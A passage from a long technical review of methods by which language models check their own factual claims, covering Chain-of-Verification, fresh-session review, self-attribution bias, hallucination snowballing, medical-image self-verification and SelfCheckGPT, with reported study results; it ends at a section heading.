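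The results suggest that checking each claim in a separate prompt helps a weaker model even when it has the source document. The test used 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark in which one of two summaries of a document contains a subtle error. ChatGPT judged 71.2% of items correctly with separate prompts and 63.3% when it wrote out and checked every claim in a single prompt. GPT-4 scored 76.2% with separate prompts and 75.5% when it reasoned step by step in one prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. Since the models didn't need to recall any facts, anchoring on a remembered answer can't explain ChatGPT's gain. It probably did better because it judged only one claim at a time.

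George and Stuhlmüller then applied the method to summaries that answered a question using eight abstracts. After GPT-4 revised its summaries using the separate critiques, the number of reported errors fell from 1.26 to 0.69 per summary. When GPT-4 listed the false claims in its own summary and revised it in the ordinary way, the number rose from 1.55 to 2.13. Part of the drop is to be expected, because the same kind of checker wrote the critiques and counted the remaining errors. When George and Stuhlmüller reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts themselves, they agreed with it on every claim it had passed but on only 66% of those it had flagged.

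False rejections are still a problem with newer models. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer medical questions and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, check each claim against clinical guidelines. Only 45% to 51% of the flagged claims were real hallucinations. This may be partly because a strong model makes few false claims, which lowers precision even if the checker is no worse. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the real hallucinations, but three runs together caught 71% to 80% because the checker missed different errors each time.

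### What a claim loses when cut from its text

Every claim-by-claim method has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897," which contains her nationality, profession and date of birth. A method that checks this sentence as one claim may discard the other facts when only the day is wrong, but splitting it into small pieces can lose some of the meaning.

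Pronouns are the simplest case. "She left there in 1931" can't be checked without the sentences that identify the person and the place. According to Amatya and colleagues, evaluation methods have handled this in different ways. SAFE, a Google method, extracts each claim, rewrites its vague references, and then removes claims that aren't relevant to the prompt. The later VeriScore uses the surrounding sentences when it extracts claims and skips statements that can't be verified. The VeriScore paper argues that SAFE's relevance filter also discards many claims that could be checked. A self-checking system faces the same trade-off when it writes its questions.

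A verification question can also fail to test the claim it was written for. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the cross-check with a draft that mentions "the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas". The verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the answer is 1836, and they say that the cross-check should report an inconsistency. But both dates are right, since Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States nine years later. The check would reject a true claim because the question is about a different event, and this error is easy to miss because the answer is accurate.

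Some errors are in the links between claims. George and Stuhlmüller found summaries that implied a connection between two independent findings, and others that presented a study's purpose as its result. Checking only whether each finding appears in its source could miss a false connection between them. For example, a biography might say "Carnoy moved to Edinburgh because Glasgow refused her a post" when both events happened but the refusal wasn't why she moved. Catching this requires a question about the reason, such as "Why did Carnoy move to Edinburgh?"

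Checking claims one at a time also ignores that errors come in groups. George and Stuhlmüller multiply the claims' probabilities as if each claim were right or wrong independently, which they say they do for simplicity. But if a model has confused two botanists with the same surname, the birthplace, university and employer may all be wrong. Separate questions may then give three answers about the same wrong person, each apparently confirming its claim.

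Careful reconstruction can limit these losses. Goren and colleagues split drafts into claims, edited the doubtful ones and asked the model to turn the claims back into coherent text. They report that the rebuilt text kept most of the selected information and most of the dependencies between claims.

### Results on newer models

Later studies found smaller gains in precision and, in long answers, larger losses of true material. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Chain-of-Verification on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open Alibaba model. It used FactScore to evaluate biographies, and LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long, detailed answers on many subjects. On LongFact, recall is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1, so it measures how much correct detail the answer gives.

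| Qwen2.5 model | Biography FactScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 36.6 → 40.1 | 60.0 → 60.5 | 52.2 → 32.6 |
| 14 billion | 46.8 → 46.0 | 68.5 → 67.6 | 61.4 → 38.0 |
| 32 billion | 40.0 → 45.9 | 69.1 → 71.8 | 53.1 → 37.9 |

On LongFact, the middle model went from roughly 39 supported claims per answer to 24. Since precision hardly changed, unsupported claims must have fallen by about the same proportion, from around 18 to 12. These counts are approximate because of the cap on recall, but they suggest that the process shortened the text without distinguishing right claims from wrong ones. A language model judge preferred the shortened LongFact answers to the originals in only 16% to 20% of comparisons.

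Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, found the same problem with factor+revise, the version that did best in the original experiments. They scored answers by VeriScore's F1, which combines precision and recall and so penalises missing detail. With Llama 3.1 70B, factor+revise left the score almost unchanged on LongFact (64.3 to 63.8) and biographies (37.1 to 37.7), and lowered it by about two points on two other prompt sets. With the 8B version, it lowered the score on all four sets, from 63.1 to 44.1 on LongFact. They attribute this to shorter answers, which had high precision but low recall.

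The measure explains part of the contrast with the 2023 results, since the same shortening would have raised FactScore results. The length of the draft probably explains more. Llama 65B wrote biographies of about 17 facts, whereas the middle Qwen model's LongFact answers contained more than 50 claims. Rewriting a long answer around dozens of questions gives the model many more chances to leave something out. The age of the model is a weaker explanation, because Li and colleagues also used models without instruction training, like those in the original experiments, and these models' biography scores improved at two of the three sizes.

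Chen and colleagues added retrieved documents to the verification step, which raised the 70B model's LongFact score from 63.8 to 67.4. Simply putting documents in the original prompt gave 72.7. So long answers are limited by how the process turns its findings into a new text, as well as by what the model knows.

On short questions, where there is little text to lose, the results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports results averaged over several models on about 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks. Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.0% on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining two pieces of information, but asking the models to reason step by step did about as well, at 83.3%. On everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.5%. The gains were larger on the three sets of mathematics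 problems, at 4 to 10 points, so checking helped more with reasoning than with recall, as it did with whole-answer review.

The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.2, which Goren and colleagues used to compare Chain-of-Verification with a method that makes doubtful claims vaguer. Their method asks the model how confident it is in each claim and replaces the uncertain ones with less specific statements. A doubtful "born in 1904" might become "born in the early twentieth century". To compare methods fairly, they measured how much information each one kept, using the formula

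$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

where E is the set of all things of the same kind as the subject (all people, for a person) and E_c is the set of those that fit the claim. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom about 20,000 were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits about 135,000 people and scores 0.28.

When both methods kept the same amount of information, Chain-of-Verification's answers had a higher share of unsupported claims. Averaged over five models, the gap was 15.6 percentage points on biographies and 20.6 on LongFact. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.2, didn't close the gap, which was 20.7 points on biographies and 39.6 on LongFact. Asking a model to revise its whole draft by removing doubtful claims or making them less specific gave smaller average gaps against the same method, at 11.2 and 4.5 points. All these gaps are between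 editing methods, not between an edited answer and the unedited draft. Each is measured at the amount of information kept by the method being compared, so the gaps don't rank those methods exactly.

Still, the confidence scores came from a prompt that contained the entire draft and all of its claims, so this method should have done badly if anchoring were the main obstacle to self-checking. It may have done well because it had a better option than deleting a doubtful claim. Answering check questions without the draft can reveal a conflict between 1904 and 1907, but a model that can't tell which year is right loses information if it drops the date and risks a new error if it swaps one year for the other.

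## Reviewing in a fresh session and in the same conversation

Chain-of-Verification hides the draft while the model answers its check questions. A model can also review its whole answer in a fresh session, where it sees the draft but not the conversation around it. The model has the same knowledge in the fresh session as in the original one, so apart from chance, any difference in what it catches comes from the rest of the context.

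### How one wrong word leads to more

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early reason to expect a difference between the two settings. In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

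The experiment had three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another, which was never possible. A model that got the answer wrong went on to invent support for it, such as a factor, a senator's degree or a flight. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the invented claim by itself in a new session. The table gives the share of these false claims that each model recognised as false.

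| | Prime numbers | Senators | Flights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36.9% | 68.6% | 96.6% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 94.3% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 86.7% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 94% |

ChatGPT's figure for senators may be slightly too high, since the published count of 98 out of 153 is 64%. Zhang and colleagues added Llama 2 in the 2024 version of the paper. They also repeated the test on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available in March 2024, which recognised 91% and 93%.

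This happens because the models answer before they reason. GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.4%. These questions take several steps to work out, but a model has to produce that first word in a single step. The word then stays in the context, and the most natural continuation is an argument for it. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads to more mistakes that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

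Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. It didn't help Llama 2. When the 2024 version put three problems into one question, both OpenAI models were wrong more than half the time even with that instruction. Raising the temperature to 0.9 hardly changed the error rates, so resampling these answers would often have repeated the same wrong first word.

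Anchoring in a review probably works in much the same way. Like GPT-4 after it had written "no", a model reviewing its draft has text in its context that makes agreement the more likely continuation. In Kumaran and colleagues' test with latitudes, anchoring affected confidence as well as the final choice. Seeing its earlier choice raised Gemma's confidence in that choice by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it gave Gemma no new information.

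Models don't always stick with an answer they are shown. Kumaran and colleagues also gave a model the easy task of saying which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one before asking again. The model abandoned the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer. It could work out from the question that the displayed answer was wrong. A botanist's year of birth can't be worked out from the question, so I expect anchoring to matter more for claims of that kind.

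In the test of snowballing, the models answered in a new session and were also asked an easier question, since checking whether 13 divides 9677 is much simpler than checking whether 9677 is prime. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the easier question in the original conversation, so the results don't show how much each change mattered. They support asking about each claim separately, as in the factored version of Chain-of-Verification, more directly than they support rereading a whole draft in a new session.

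Every claim in the test was also false, so the percentages don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones. For the prime numbers, the right answer to every check question was "no". GPT-4 had also said "no" to 75% of the original questions, so a general tendency to say "no" may account for part of its 92.5%. That tendency can't explain its results on the other two tasks, where its wrong first answer was "yes".

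### Cross-Context Review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) directly tested whole-draft review in a new session. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Song then had five errors planted in each, 150 in total. For example, one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created, and a function for counting business days treated Saturdays as working days.

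The same model reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions. The subagent in the table is a separate session that the main session starts. It received the user's original request but not the rest of the conversation.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
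| Subagent | The original request and the text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision and recall count only the planted errors as real ones, and F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Song calculated the score for each review and averaged the results. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. A fresh session and a single same-session review each found about 1.4 of the five errors per text. The fresh session scored slightly higher because it reported fewer other problems, 3.1 per text against 4.2. Song counted all of these as false alarms, though some may have been real faults that nobody had planted. On factual errors alone, the same-session review found 50% and the fresh session found 48%.

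The fresh session's lead over the second same-session review is statistically robust (p = 0.004), but its leads over the subagent (p = 0.057) and a single same-session review (p = 0.26) could be chance. Most of the robust lead came from the first of the three runs. It was 18.5 points in that run, 2.5 in the second and zero in the third. Because this comparison is with a repeated review, it is evidence against reviewing twice in the same conversation, but it doesn't show that a fresh review beats a single review there.

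Song claimed much more in the first version of the paper, which tested only the first run. It reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. Song withdrew the claim about the ranking in the revised version because the fresh session had come first only in run 1. Song also excluded one same-session run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's own output. That run had the lowest same-session score, and including it would make all three of the fresh session's leads significant. Song describes the remaining records as unverified.

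The paper itself contained hallucinated claims. A fresh session that reviewed the draft found 15 errors, mostly in the numbers and the structure, but missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 reference entries. A later session that concentrated on the references found them. The published version still credited *Self-Correction Bench* with figures that aren't in it, a mistake Song found only by checking each citation against its source.

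Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about hallucination. The model didn't arrive at the planted errors by itself, so the same-session reviewer had less of its own reasoning to defend. The same-session reviews were also in Korean, while the others were in English. The English reviews may have received less credit because the program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions, but they may also have benefited if the model reasons better in English. Song can't tell which effect is larger.

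A new session does give a different random draw. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found that two fresh reviews by Claude together caught 42.7% of the planted errors, compared with 27.1% for one. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the total to 56.7%. That wasn't significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews caught, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Of the errors that either of two fresh Claude sessions caught, both caught about half (52.2%), compared with 37% to 46% for pairs of different models. Sessions of the same model share many blind spots, which starting a new session doesn't remove.

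### Whose text it is

A new session changes the apparent author of the draft as well as removing the conversation. In the original conversation the draft stands in the model's own turn, and in a new one it arrives in a message from the user. *Self-Correction Bench* isolates this difference by putting the same error in each place and counting how often the model still reaches the right answer. The blind spot is the proportion of that success which disappears when the error is in the model's own turn:

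$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own turn than for the same errors in the user's message. With a drop of that size, a model that recovered from 60% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 21% of them in its own turn.

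These were mostly planted errors in arithmetic and mathematics. The benefit was much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, including factual ones. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The blind spot was also small, and sometimes reversed, in models trained to reason. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot without moving the text. Moving a draft into a new session is therefore one of several ways to prompt a second look, and is probably less useful for current reasoning models.

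*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged their own work more leniently in the conversation that produced it than in a new one. Naming the model as the author had little effect, so where the text appears seems to matter more than a statement about who wrote it.

An authorship label can still make a difference when a model has to choose between two answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options in a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each model then answered the questions normally in a new session. If it was right, it was shown its argument for a wrong option and asked to answer again. The argument appeared either without an author or with a note that it "was produced by you in a separate earlier session" in response to the same question. The note left out the instruction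 to defend a wrong answer.

| | Changed to a wrong answer, no label | With the label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |
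| Average | 48.7% | 55.7% | +7.1 |

The label increased the rate of changed answers in every model, by 7.1 points on average. The argument itself had a much larger effect, making the models abandon a correct answer almost half the time even without a label. Facts were among the subjects where this happened most. The models abandoned 62.6% of their correct answers in the category "global facts", compared with 20.9% in elementary mathematics.

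A checker faces a similar choice when it can recall the right date but is shown a confident wrong draft. The results suggest that a review prompt should present the draft without saying that the model wrote it, which takes no extra work. But Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, and they didn't test whether labeling the draft as the model's own also makes a model more willing to accept a correct argument. If it does, the label may make models more compliant in general without making them worse at checking.

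### What a fresh reviewer can't know

The conversation that biases a reviewer may also contain information the reviewer needs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, used 47 public design documents to measure what reviewers lose without that conversation. The title comes from a Google method in which one long session (the elephant) writes a design with a developer, and new sessions (the goldfish) review it without seeing the discussion.

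A model planted nine defects in each document, and another session wrote a conversation in which a developer and an assistant agreed on the decisions behind the design. In one case, the developer asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design said five minutes. Two reviewers running the same Claude Opus model in new sessions then looked for defects. One received only the document. The other also received the conversation, which the prompt presented as the reviewer's own earlier exchange.

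| Type of planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| The design leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The design conflicts with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The defect is visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% follows from the experiment's design, because Farrag discarded any conflict that a reader could spot from the document alone. The row on omitted decisions is more informative because it had no such filter. A reader can often notice an omission from the document alone. For example, if a design requires event logging but no longer mentions that tests should not write to disk, a careful reader may ask how the tests avoid doing so. Even so, the reviewer without the conversation missed more than a third of the omissions.

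The conversation made almost no difference on defects that both reviewers could see, even though the prompt presented it as the reviewer's own. This is evidence against a large anchoring effect from conversation history alone. But neither reviewer had written the document, and the conversation didn't contain arguments for the planted defects, as it might have if the model had made those mistakes itself.

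Song's subagent, which saw the original request, did no better than a reviewer that saw only the text, whereas Farrag's reviewer did much better with the conversation. The results probably differ because the kinds of error differed. Most of Song's planted errors were visible in the text or contradicted general knowledge, so seeing the request would have helped little. Farrag deliberately included errors that depended on what the developer had said.

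The same problem can arise with a biography. Suppose the user has said that family papers give Elspeth Carnoy's year of birth as 1907, and the draft gives 1904. A reviewer in the same conversation can catch the error by rereading the user's message. A fresh reviewer has only its memory, and if it also remembers 1904, it will pass the claim. If the draft correctly gives 1907, it may even flag the date as wrong. Factored verification has the same weakness when its questions leave out what the user said.

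A finished text can also hide where an error came from. *The Hallucination Snowball* reports a test with 346 planted errors in a pipeline of four AI agents that wrote financial analyses. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the last, because the agents had turned false figures into calculations and then into prose. Checking facts before the model builds on them should therefore catch more errors than reviewing only the final text.

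One remedy is to give the fresh reviewer the user's requirements and facts along with the draft, but leave out the model's earlier reasoning. Passing on the whole conversation may also work. When Farrag lengthened the conversation from about 2,000 words to about 10,000 for 15 of the documents, the share of omitted decisions that the reviewer found fell by 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Farrag suggests a short record of the agreed decisions as a cheaper alternative, but didn't test whether it would stay accurate as the decisions changed.

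## Hidden drafts and repeated errors in medical image questions

Chain-of-Verification hides the draft on the assumption that models repeat their errors largely because they can see it. The strongest evidence that hiding it isn't enough comes from questions about medical images. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, receives a scan and a question such as "Which lung shows the abnormality?" It consults no outside source, so it has to both answer the question and check its answer using only the image and the medicine it learned in training.

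### How often models accept their own wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models, three of them specialised in medicine, on five sets of medical image questions. Each model answered the questions, and the researchers kept those answers fixed. The same model then judged each answer correct or incorrect in a fresh context, where it received the image, the question and the "proposed answer", with no mention of who wrote it. A language model graded the answers against the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with its grades on 98 of 100 examples.

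The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, from 46% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model. Judging by the published averages, they also rejected about 19% of their right answers. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on samples of questions about general images than on medical ones.

A checker that accepts nearly every answer will have much higher odds of error on wrong answers than on right ones, whoever wrote them. Leniency could therefore explain a result in the first version of the paper, which reported that the odds of a checking error were 57 times higher when the answer was wrong and took this as a sign that the checker inherits the blind spots of the model that answered. The revised paper has a better test, in which each of the six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers from all six without knowing which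 model had written them.

Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. Jin and colleagues compared the odds of acceptance, which are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. The odds were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was, how convincing each model's errors were, and how hard the question was. A model that accepted 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept about 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

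The models also favored their own right answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The 7-point difference between these gaps is statistically significant on average, but three of the six models account for nearly all of it. Jin and colleagues treat the preference for right answers as a general preference for self-generated text. It could equally come from models accepting any answer they would have given themselves, right or wrong.

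### Solving the question again without the draft

If the draft were misleading the model, the model should do better without it. Jin and colleagues had the models answer the same questions in a fresh context that contained the image and the question but not the draft. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a more detailed count of 1,503 wrong answers, the models corrected few of them.

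| Second answer, with the draft hidden | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same error, or an answer compatible with it | 1,138 | 75.7% |
| Different error, or unclear | 240 | 16.0% |
| Correct | 125 | 8.3% |

On questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, the models corrected 13.9% of their errors. Random guessing would have corrected about half, so most of the errors were not unlucky guesses.

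A check can miss an error because the model is anchored on its draft or because it would make the same mistake without the draft. Hiding the draft helps only in the first case. Suppose a draft says that an abnormality is in the left lung when it's in the right. If the model would say "right" when asked afresh but accepts "left" when it sees the draft, the error is due to anchoring, and hiding the draft removes it. If the model also says "left" when asked afresh, because it misreads the image or has learned something false about such scans, hiding the draft leaves the error in place, and the check may even look like independent confirmation. A separate question could expose most of the snowballed errors in the previous section.

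The medical tests also showed anchoring. In 255 cases, Phi-4 had accepted its draft even though its second answer was different. When the researchers replaced the draft with the second answer, the model accepted that too in 73% of these cases. When one answer was yes and the other no, it accepted both 93% of the time. Hiding the draft prevents this kind of agreement, but the model may still misread the image.

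The 79.0% figure may overstate the models' confidence in their wrong answers. In a related control, the second attempt used the original prompt at temperature 0. If the main test ran the same way, the setup itself caused some of the repetition, even for low-confidence answers. This possibility matters for explaining the errors but less for judging the check, because a system that re-asks a question this way will get the repeated answer whatever the cause.

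Inattention to the image also does not fully explain the models' poor checking. The first version of the paper suggested that it did, because the models attended to the image less when checking than when answering. The revised version tested this by outlining the relevant region of the scan. The models then accepted fewer wrong answers (by 7.6 points) but also fewer right ones (by 6.4), so they were hardly better at telling them apart. In another test, the models judged whether a marked region lay on a given side of the image's midpoint. They were right in 48% of attempts with no help, 44% when the prompt supplied a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57% when it supplied the coordinate that settled the question, so they often failed to draw the right conclusion even from the relevant fact.

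### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck around that result. It rechecks only the answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the draft, which gives a rival answer. MirageCheck uses this rival to identify what has to be settled from the image, not as a vote against the draft, and three steps follow from it.

In the Contrast step, the model sees the draft and the rival but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. If the draft says the fluid is around the left lung and the rival says the right, the question might be "On which side of the chest is there fluid?" In the Measure step, the model sees the image and the question in a fresh context, without either answer, and records what it observes. In the Bind step, the model receives the observation and the two answers in random order, without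 the image or any indication of which answer was the draft. It picks the answer that the observation supports better. The draft stays accepted only if the model picks it.

The method resembles Chain-of-Verification with a separate cross-check, but it bases its question on a disagreement between two answers. A question written from the draft alone may test a detail the model would get wrong the same way again, or one that doesn't determine whether the draft is right. A disagreement at least points to something the model is unsure about.

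A pilot version caught 23.9% of the false acceptances but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The share of false acceptances it caught was larger than the share of correct ones it overturned in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The pilot could only flag a draft when the second answer differed from it, which happened for about a quarter of the errors in the earlier test, and this probably limited how many it could catch.

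The final comparison included Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), from *Let's Think in Two Steps* by Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025). They found that models judging whether software agents and robots have completed a task tend strongly to approve failures, which they call agreement bias. In SGV, the model first describes a good result without seeing the work it will judge, then judges the work with that description in its context. The table averages each model's results over the five datasets, then averages over the six models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so accepting everything scores 50%. The column for rejected right answers can be calculated from the other two.

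| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| SGV | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

The reported reduction of 14.6 percentage points is the drop from SGV's 59.4% to MirageCheck's 44.8%, or about 25% in relative terms. The paper's main results table gives different averages, 58.9% and 39.5%, which would make the drop 19.4 points. The smaller figure, 14.6, is therefore safer to quote.

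MirageCheck removed 37% of the ordinary check's false acceptances and 21% of its correct ones. It therefore caught more errors than the pilot but was no more selective. If 60 of 100 answers were wrong, which is close to the models' error rate on these questions, the ordinary check would pass about 43 wrong answers and 33 right ones. MirageCheck would pass about 27 wrong and 26 right, so around half of the answers it approved would still be wrong. It also needed about nine model calls per answer on the two datasets where Jin and colleagues counted them.

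A simpler rule, which accepts a draft only if the second, independent answer agrees with it, achieves some of the gain. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, this rule lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 72.5% to 64.9%, whereas MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. Rejecting accepted answers at random gave lower balanced accuracy than either method. Jin and colleagues say that this random control rejected as many answers as MirageCheck, but according to the published rates it overturned only about 9% of acceptances, far fewer than MirageCheck did. This mismatch doesn't change the conclusion, because random rejection can only move balanced accuracy towards 50%.

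Hiding the answers also helped less than choosing the right question. When Jin and colleagues let the model see both answers during the Measure step, acceptance of wrong answers on another dataset rose by 3.0 points. Telling the model which answer was the draft during the Bind step added 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

Better detection improved the answers only slightly. Jin and colleagues also fed each verdict back to the model and let it revise, with up to five checks per question. Among questions the model first answered incorrectly, MirageCheck cut the share where the check ever approved a wrong answer from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy rose from 38.6% to 41.3%.

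### Giving the checker one claim

Apodex 1.1, a system in which a lead AI agent assigns work to others, has a similar design. Apodex (2026) calls a separate context essential for a verifier, because one that inherits the whole history of the work tends to anchor on its assumptions, but says that separation alone is insufficient. A verifier that solves the whole problem again can introduce a second set of errors, whereas the second attempts of Jin and colleagues' models mostly repeated the first error. Each verifier in Apodex 1.1 instead gets one specific claim, with the evidence for it and any requirement it has to meet, and tries to refute it. The verifiers can also look for independent sources, so their performance wouldn't show how well a model can check itself from memory.

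*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) measured the benefit of a narrow task by splitting checking into a step that proposes possible errors and a step that judges whether each one is real. With the same open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, AUROC was 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for judging single proposed errors. The model saw the full solution in both cases, so hiding it can't explain the gain. However, the two scores are for different tasks, and the second doesn't cover errors that the first step never proposes.

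### From images to remembered facts

Models can also accept their own errors at a similar rate on closed-book questions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and was then asked to verify its answers. It accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, close to the 71.0% for medical images. In a test on 1,929 of the questions, with authorship hidden, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Part of this gap arises because Gemma's own wrong answers all came from questions it had failed, whereas GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to every question, including the many that Gemma could answer.

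These results show that Gemma accepts its errors when it sees them, but not how often it would repeat them with the draft hidden. With hidden drafts, models may repeat fewer errors about remembered facts than about images. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and separately asked a narrow closed-book question about each candidate. In 60.66% of its errors on the two-candidate questions, one Claude configuration had answered both narrow questions correctly, and in at most 5.5% it had answered both incorrectly. Asking the narrow questions as a check could therefore have exposed more than half of its errors, whereas the medical models corrected 8.3% of theirs by solving the question again.

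Model strength may explain as much of that contrast as the subject matter. Jin and colleagues tested small models, like the ones in which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found large gaps in knowledge. The narrow questions about scientists also had an advantage because the researchers knew which fact decided each item, while a model checking its own draft has to identify that fact itself.

Models may also recognise facts they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the right ones, and they kept that ability longer when trained on unrelated material. This supports showing the model the claim it is checking, whereas anchoring suggests hiding it. But the researchers supplied the wrong answers the models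 learned to reject, and the trivia and medical results suggest that a model has more trouble rejecting its own errors.

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts in later training. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the old one and the new one. An open question with the draft hidden would therefore catch an outdated claim that a yes/no check would pass.

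Models also rely on memory to answer image questions more than it appears. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, swapped chest X-rays for ones with the opposite correct answer. Four systems that did use the image still repeated their original answer in about half of the cases they had first answered correctly. Asadi (2026), in *Mirage*, reports a model that took first place on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without seeing any images. So a wrong answer about a scan, like a wrong birth date, can come from what a model has learned to expect. Hiding the draft would not remove either error, because the model would still have the same expectations when it checked the answer.

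The remedy carries over less well than the problem to biographies written from memory, because the model has no source to recheck. In the Measure step, MirageCheck returns to the image, which contains the answer even if the model misread it the first time. If the draft of a biography gives Elspeth Carnoy's birth year as 1904 and the rival gives 1907, the obvious contrast question is when she was born, which the model has already answered twice. A different question that separates the two years, such as how old she was when she entered university in 1922, might help, but only if the model learned her age separately from her year of birth.

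## Comparing an answer with fresh samples (SelfCheckGPT)

A model writing from memory has no source to recheck, but it can write the whole answer again. SelfCheckGPT, introduced by Manakul and colleagues, does this 20 times and compares each sentence of the draft with each new answer. Facts about a person should stay much the same across the answers if the model knows them and vary if it is guessing. The new answers come from a prompt that doesn't contain the draft, so the draft can't anchor them. The method also avoids the question-writing step in Chain-of-Verification, where a badly chosen question can leave a claim unchecked.

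### How the check runs

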